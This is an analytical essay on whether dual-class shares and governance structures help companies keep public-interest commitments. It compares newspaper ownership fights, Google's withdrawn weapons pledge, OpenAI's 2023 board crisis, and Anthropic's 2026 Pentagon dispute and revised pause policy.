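Studies of corporate social responsibility give mixed evidence on whether insiders protected by dual-class shares use their freedom for the public good. Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021), in *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, found that companies performed worse in this area when insiders' control exceeded their financial stake, mainly in how they treated employees and local communities. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CSR performance of dual-class firms in different life cycle stages*, used American data from 1991 to 2018 and found that young dual-class companies did less for social responsibility than their equal-vote counterparts, while mature ones did more.

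This is almost the reverse of the pattern in share values. Founders of mature companies may be spending shareholders' money on causes they care about, which investors would consider wasteful but the beneficiaries would not. Or mature companies may have more to spend and a reputation to protect.

Family companies are a useful comparison because many dual-class companies are controlled by a family. *Are Family Firms Greener* (Ginglinger, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that family companies promise less about the environment but deliver more. Ratings that reward companies for publishing promises would therefore understate their performance. Controlling owners also don't necessarily ignore investors. Gillan, Sekerci and Starks (2023) found that managers responded to investors' environmental preferences, as reflected in share prices, and responded more strongly at family and dual-class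 companies. A controlling owner with much of their wealth in the shares has good reason to watch the price.

These scores cover matters ranging from charitable gifts to factory emissions, but none measures whether a company kept a particular promise when doing so became expensive.

### Newspapers

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave themselves ten votes a share when the company listed in 2004. In a letter to investors, they cited the New York Times, the Washington Post and Dow Jones, which used unequal votes to protect serious journalism from pressure over quarterly results. Newspapers are probably the closest precedent for an AI lab that promises caution, because editorial independence can cost money and outsiders struggle to measure it.

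At the New York Times Company, the Ochs-Sulzberger family controls a class of shares that elects about 70% of the board, and public shareholders elect the rest. In 2006 a fund manager at Morgan Stanley, which held about 7% of the company, began campaigning against this structure. The following April, holders of 42% of the public shares withheld their votes from the directors they could elect. The family refused to change the structure, and Morgan Stanley sold its shares that autumn.

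Two other investment firms then bought almost a fifth of the company and won two board seats in 2008, but the family's votes kept them from taking control. Advertising revenue was collapsing, and in 2009 the company suspended its dividend, which cut off income to the family too, and borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at about 14% interest. The family kept control, and the paper later recovered by selling digital subscriptions. Besides the family's votes, the company had needed a lender willing to help and a family willing to go without dividends.

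Knight Ridder, which owned 32 daily newspapers, had shares with equal votes. Its profit margins were close to 20%, but its share price was weak. In November 2005 its largest shareholder, Private Capital Management, which had about 19% of the shares, demanded that the board sell the company. Two other large shareholders backed the demand. Four months later Knight Ridder agreed to be sold for $4.5 billion.

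The buyer, McClatchy, was a newspaper company whose founding family controlled it through shares with extra votes. It borrowed heavily for the purchase, resold 12 of the papers, cut staff repeatedly as the industry declined, and went bankrupt in 2020. The family's control protected McClatchy from other shareholders, but not from its creditors or its own bad investment.

The Bancroft family owned about a quarter of Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, but held 64% of the votes, so nobody could force them to sell the company. In 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered $60 a share, about 65% above the market price. Family members with just over half of all the votes opposed the bid at first, largely because they feared for the paper's independence. Over the next three months enough of them changed their minds for the sale to go through. None of the family ran the company,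 its shares had done poorly for years, and some relatives had long wanted more income from their holdings.

They did obtain a written promise of editorial independence and a five-member committee to enforce it. The new owners needed the committee's approval to appoint or dismiss the top editors. Within five months of the sale, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure from the owners, and the committee complained that it had learned of this too late.

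In *Changing Owners, Changing Content* (2018), Allison Archer and Joshua Clinton compared every front-page story and editorial in the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times over 27 months, before and after the Journal's sale. Political coverage on the Journal's front page increased markedly relative to the Times after the sale, and comparisons with USA Today and the Washington Post gave similar results. The amount of politics in the Journal's editorials did not change. All the papers covered the 2008 election, so comparing them over the same months largely removes its effect. The study measured the amount of political news rather than its slant, so it shows that a new owner changed the paper but not that the Journal became less honest.

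### Investors who wanted more caution

Unequal votes also block shareholders who want a company to be more careful. After the 2024 season of annual meetings, Sustainalytics' *How Unequal Shareholder Rights Influence Proxy Voting Outcomes and Corporate Governance* reported that official vote results at companies with unequal voting shares often differed significantly from what shareholders in general appeared to want.

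Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are clear examples. Shareholders asked Meta to report on its progress in protecting children, and asked both companies to report on the risk that generative AI would spread false information. The last column shows estimated support excluding insiders' votes.

| Meeting | Subject | Support among all votes | Estimated support among outside votes |
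|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Child safety | about 16% | about 54% |
| Meta, 2024 | False information from AI | about 17% | about 53% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | False information from AI | about 18% | about 46% |

If insiders cast a fraction *c* of the votes and all oppose a proposal, its support among outsiders is its total support divided by 1 − *c*. Insiders cast roughly two-thirds of the votes at Meta, so a proposal they opposed would have received only about 33% of the total vote even if every outsider had supported it.

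These proposals were for reports rather than delays, and they were advisory, so even a majority vote would not have bound either company. But directors find it awkward to ignore a majority, while a 17% vote looks like a fringe concern. Anthropic's public shareholders are in a similar position. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

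The coal-mine research suggested that large investors can make a company safer by watching its managers. Under founder control, they can still watch but can do little about what they see.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

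Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the new principles in a blog post, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer ruled out weapons as a category.

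Page and Brin held about 51% of Alphabet's votes at the time, so they could have insisted on keeping the pledge, but they did not. No outside shareholder could have replaced the board for keeping it, and no investor is known to have campaigned against it. Investors may have welcomed the prospect of military contracts, and executives with shares had their own reasons to want them. But Alphabet was one of the most profitable companies in the world and did not need the money to survive.

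Employees won the pledge when Google was struggling to reassure the researchers it depended on. By 2025 they probably had less power to defend it, because the company had been through large layoffs and in 2024 had dismissed about 50 people after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Shareholders who wanted to restore the pledge would have needed the votes of Page or Brin.

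## What happened when a lab's commitments put money at risk?

Google gave up its pledge on weapons when it didn't need the money and no investor could have forced it to. Three decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic are harder tests because each put a lot of money at risk. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use of its models, and in the same week it dropped its promise to pause development.

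### OpenAI dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI relied on its non-profit board to put the mission before profit, and investors could not remove the board's directors. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified in the 2026 trial that she had believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and one of the four, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). McCauley described repeated crises and resistance to oversight, and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

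The directors had much less evidence about particular safety decisions. One allegation was about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI had announced that month. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he doesn't know whether the model went through the review. Much of his information came secondhand from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The crisis therefore tested whether the board could dismiss a chief executive it distrusted, not whether it could stop a dangerous release.

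### Venture funds, Microsoft and the staff

The venture capital firms Thrive, Khosla and Sequoia had invested hundreds of millions of dollars and wanted Altman back. *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) reported that some of them considered suing the directors. A lawsuit would have been slow and probably weak, because the directors had no duty to protect investors' returns. The firms might instead have funded a new company led by Altman and Brockman, but that option disappeared when Microsoft announced it would hire both.

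Microsoft had much more leverage, as OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. There is no sign that Microsoft threatened to do so, and it publicly reaffirmed the partnership. Nadella testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and called the board's handling of it "amateur city". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

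The order of events suggests that investor pressure alone was not enough to change the board's decision. Microsoft, Thrive and OpenAI's own managers pressed the board all weekend. On Sunday the directors still appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive and told staff they stood by their decision, according to Fried and Reiter. On Monday about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Within two days the board agreed to bring Altman back.

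Microsoft's offer strengthened the employees' threat, because hundreds of people would otherwise have had to find new jobs separately. The threat also strengthened the offer, since without it Microsoft would have gained two executives and still owned a large stake in a company it didn't control.

The directors could legally have refused to bring Altman back. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that when managers told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, one director, Helen Toner, replied that this could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer at that point was "definitely" no. He signed the employees' letter, and testified that he had changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy the company.

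According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He opposed it, but the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Microsoft also had some influence over the new board. GeekWire published text messages in which Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the former treasury secretary Larry Summers was "too risky", but Summers joined. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people, and OpenAI initially chose none of them, according to The American Bazaar. One of Nadella's suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the following year.

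Nadella testified, correctly, that the board could have ignored his advice. But Altman sought that advice while negotiating his return, and asked whether Microsoft could "live with" the board he proposed. None of the directors Nadella suggested had a background in safety. When a lawyer asked why, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

### Employees as shareholders

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal led by Thrive that valued the company at about $86 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). A previous sale had valued it at $29 billion. The dismissal put the new sale in doubt until Altman returned.

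Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, reported that the buyers planned to purchase up to $1 billion of stock. Divided equally among 770 employees, that would be about $1.3 million each. The real amounts would have varied widely, and some of the stock belonged to other investors, but many employees could have lost a lot of money.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, builds a theory around this problem. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies gradually abandon social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to run it less responsibly. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect the result, so even those who dislike the plan may sell. Directors who foresee this may drop the commitments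 themselves to deter such bidders.

The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders but overlooked a more powerful group, which it calls "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits. An ordinary shareholder can sell, but skilled employees can stop a lab's research by leaving, and a cloud company can cut off access to its computers. Employees on a fixed salary usually prefer a stable employer, but shares that might multiply in value give employees a reason to accept more risk, especially when they could easily find another job if the company failed.

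The chapter's account of November 2023 is plausible but openly speculative, and the trial didn't settle what motivated the staff. Murati testified that Altman had set executives against one another and undermined her. She still wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller explanation (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Sutskever had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and by 2026 he valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

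The letter does not show whether employees signed because they were worried about money, admired Altman or wanted to save the research. The directors also made it hard for anyone to take their side, because their public statement accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no details. Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

A lab could reduce the conflict by giving employees more shares if it meets safety targets and fewer if it doesn't. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies two difficulties with this idea. Such awards usually depend on about three years of results, while a dangerous flaw may take longer to appear. Someone also has to judge whether the lab met its targets, and a board that has lost interest in safety could set easy ones. The chapter suggests an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's Trust. Paying employees in cash would avoid the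 problem, but the lab would have to raise more money from investors.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Claude became the first AI model on the military's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

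In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the term, but Anthropic refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

Defence officials argued that the limits were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. An official also told Axios that the boundaries were unclear, and that the military couldn't negotiate over individual cases or risk having Claude block a task unexpectedly. A customer planning military operations could reasonably worry about this. But if the Pentagon didn't intend to do either thing, it would have given up little by accepting the limits, apart from the freedom to decide where they applied.

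President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered its products removed within 180 days.

The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the designation threatened much more of it. Hegseth said that government contractors would have to stop using Claude in every part of their business. Anthropic replied that the law let him exclude it only from defence work. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year, and about 80% of that came from sales to businesses. If, for example, customers accounting for a tenth of those sales had dropped Claude to keep their government work, Anthropic would have lost about $1.5 billion a year.

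### What Anthropic's investors asked for

Investors, who had elected only one of Anthropic's directors, had little formal power over the decision. They tried to influence the dispute through conversations.

Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* describes efforts to calm the dispute. Amodei discussed it with major investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. The investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban covering all Pentagon contractors. They told Anthropic they supported it and hoped it would find a solution. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

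The Pentagon's main demand was that Anthropic remove the limits, so investors who urged the company to settle may have pushed it towards a concession. Reuters did not report that any investor had demanded an end to the limits.

The investors who spoke to Mathews disagreed about the limits themselves. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap opposed Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its concerns but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital publicly supported Amodei. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic, and said Amodei had done the right thing either way. These were not Anthropic's largest shareholders, so we can infer little from their views about what Amazon or Google wanted.

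Amazon was cautious. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to express concern about the designation but did not name Anthropic. Other investors said nothing in public. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make things worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to keep quiet. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they wanted Anthropic to give in.

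Anthropic's staff seem to have pushed the other way. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei would alienate a core group of employees and consumers if he appeared to surrender. Axios had already reported unease among the company's engineers about working with the Pentagon.

These employees owned valuable shares, and Anthropic was arranging for them to sell some at the time. The theory in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* implies that they should have wanted the dispute to end on almost any terms. Either they cared more about their principles than the money, or they didn't expect to lose much. OpenAI's shares had looked nearly worthless unless Altman returned, whereas Anthropic's business was growing quickly without the Pentagon. Employees who defended the limits in 2026 might not defend a commitment that threatened most of their wealth.

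### The designation in court

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one supply chain risk designation unlawful. She concluded that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had illegally retaliated against the company, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

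Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it for defence work, a much narrower ban than Hegseth had first described. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

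The majority reasoned that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A lab that convinces people it will enforce its limits may therefore look like an unreliable supplier to a customer who rejects those limits. Keeping investors out of decisions about enforcement would not have helped, because the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for being able to make those decisions.

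### Did holding firm pay?

Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's app stores in the days after OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic also reported a record number of new users in a day. Its annual revenue rate had just risen from $14 billion to about $19 billion in a few weeks. That increase was 25 times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract.

The dispute probably caused little of that growth. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, and demand for its coding product was already rising. Many people who downloaded the app may never have paid for it. Anthropic may have benefited more from keeping employees who cared about the limits, because skilled researchers are hard to replace, but nobody has measured how many would have left.

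OpenAI said its Pentagon deal also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If OpenAI's limits were as firm as Anthropic's, Anthropic gained its reputation partly by refusing in public.

In February, Anthropic faced a threat to its business customers, and some investors feared that companies would avoid it just to stay on good terms with the administration. Anthropic could not have known then that it would keep growing, so Amodei's refusal is good evidence that he would risk a large loss. By May investors had valued the company at $965 billion, so the designation had not deterred them.

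### The promise to pause

On 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy had committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. This commitment applied regardless of what other labs did.

The new version separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. It still allows a delay, but on much narrower terms. TIME reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

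Anthropic's old promise depended on its own safeguards, while the new one also depends on its position relative to its rivals. If three labs were equally advanced and all had this policy, none would have to delay, however dangerous their models were, because none would be clearly ahead. The policy would therefore bind a lab with a clear lead but not labs in a close race, which are the most tempted to skip precautions.

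Anthropic's managers and board could make this change without asking investors. They had reasonable objections to the old policy, including the difficulty of measuring risk and the pace of competitors, but Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. It could have kept the promise and accepted that it might fall behind.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. The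 center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It is a strong sign that outsiders had lost trust in the company, but many of the signers had no inside knowledge of why Anthropic changed its policy. Anthropic's defenders could answer that a company shouldn't keep publishing a promise it no longer intends to honour, but that only justifies telling the public about the change.

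### Did investors want the promise gone?

Investors had a motive to oppose a long pause. On 12 February Anthropic had announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, about 27 times its annual revenue at the time. A valuation that high makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and a long pause could have stopped that growth.

But no public evidence shows that an investor asked Anthropic to drop the promise. The company announced the funding 12 days before it changed the policy, so those investors had agreed to invest while the old promise was in force. SoftBank, by contrast, had published a condition that OpenAI change how it paid investors. Anthropic's investors may have heard about the new policy privately, or may have assumed that the company would never pause.

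The new wording fits the explanation that competition drove the change. An investor who wanted only faster growth would prefer no promise to delay, and would especially dislike one that applied when Anthropic was ahead. Managers worried about falling behind would be more willing to retain that promise. But they could also have retained it for appearances, knowing that they would decide whether its conditions were met.

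Competition and investor pressure are hard to separate because a lab that falls behind may struggle to raise money, and its managers can foresee this without investors telling them. Anthropic's managers may also have changed their minds about what a pause by one company would achieve. The company's public reasons support this explanation most directly, but a company is unlikely to announce that it weakened a safety policy to please its shareholders.

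### Comparing the three decisions

| | OpenAI's dismissal of Altman | Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic's promise to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at risk | Most of an $86 billion company | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly far more in business sales | The growth that justified a $380 billion valuation |
| Formal power | A board that investors could not remove | Managers and a board with one director elected by investors | The same managers and board |
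| Known pressure from investors | Strong, to bring Altman back | To settle, with no reported demand to drop the limits | None |
| Known pressure from staff | Strong, to bring Altman back | To keep the limits | None |
| Result | The board gave way within five days | Anthropic kept the limits and lost government work | Anthropic dropped the promise |

Legal protection from investors doesn't by itself explain whether labs kept their commitments. The board with the strongest such protection gave way fastest. Anthropic, where investors had elected one director, held out against a government, then gave up another commitment without any known pressure from investors.

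The employees' position fits the results better. The OpenAI board lost when almost the whole staff opposed it, and Anthropic held firm when an important group of employees wanted it to. But employees may have been following their leaders. In all three cases the chief executive got the outcome he supported. Altman returned to OpenAI, and Amodei kept Anthropic's limits on military use and changed its policy on pausing.

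None of these cases involved investors demanding that a lab break a safety commitment its chief executive wanted to keep, which is the situation Anthropic's share structure is mainly meant for. At OpenAI the chief executive and the investors were on the same side, and in the Pentagon dispute the demand came from a customer.
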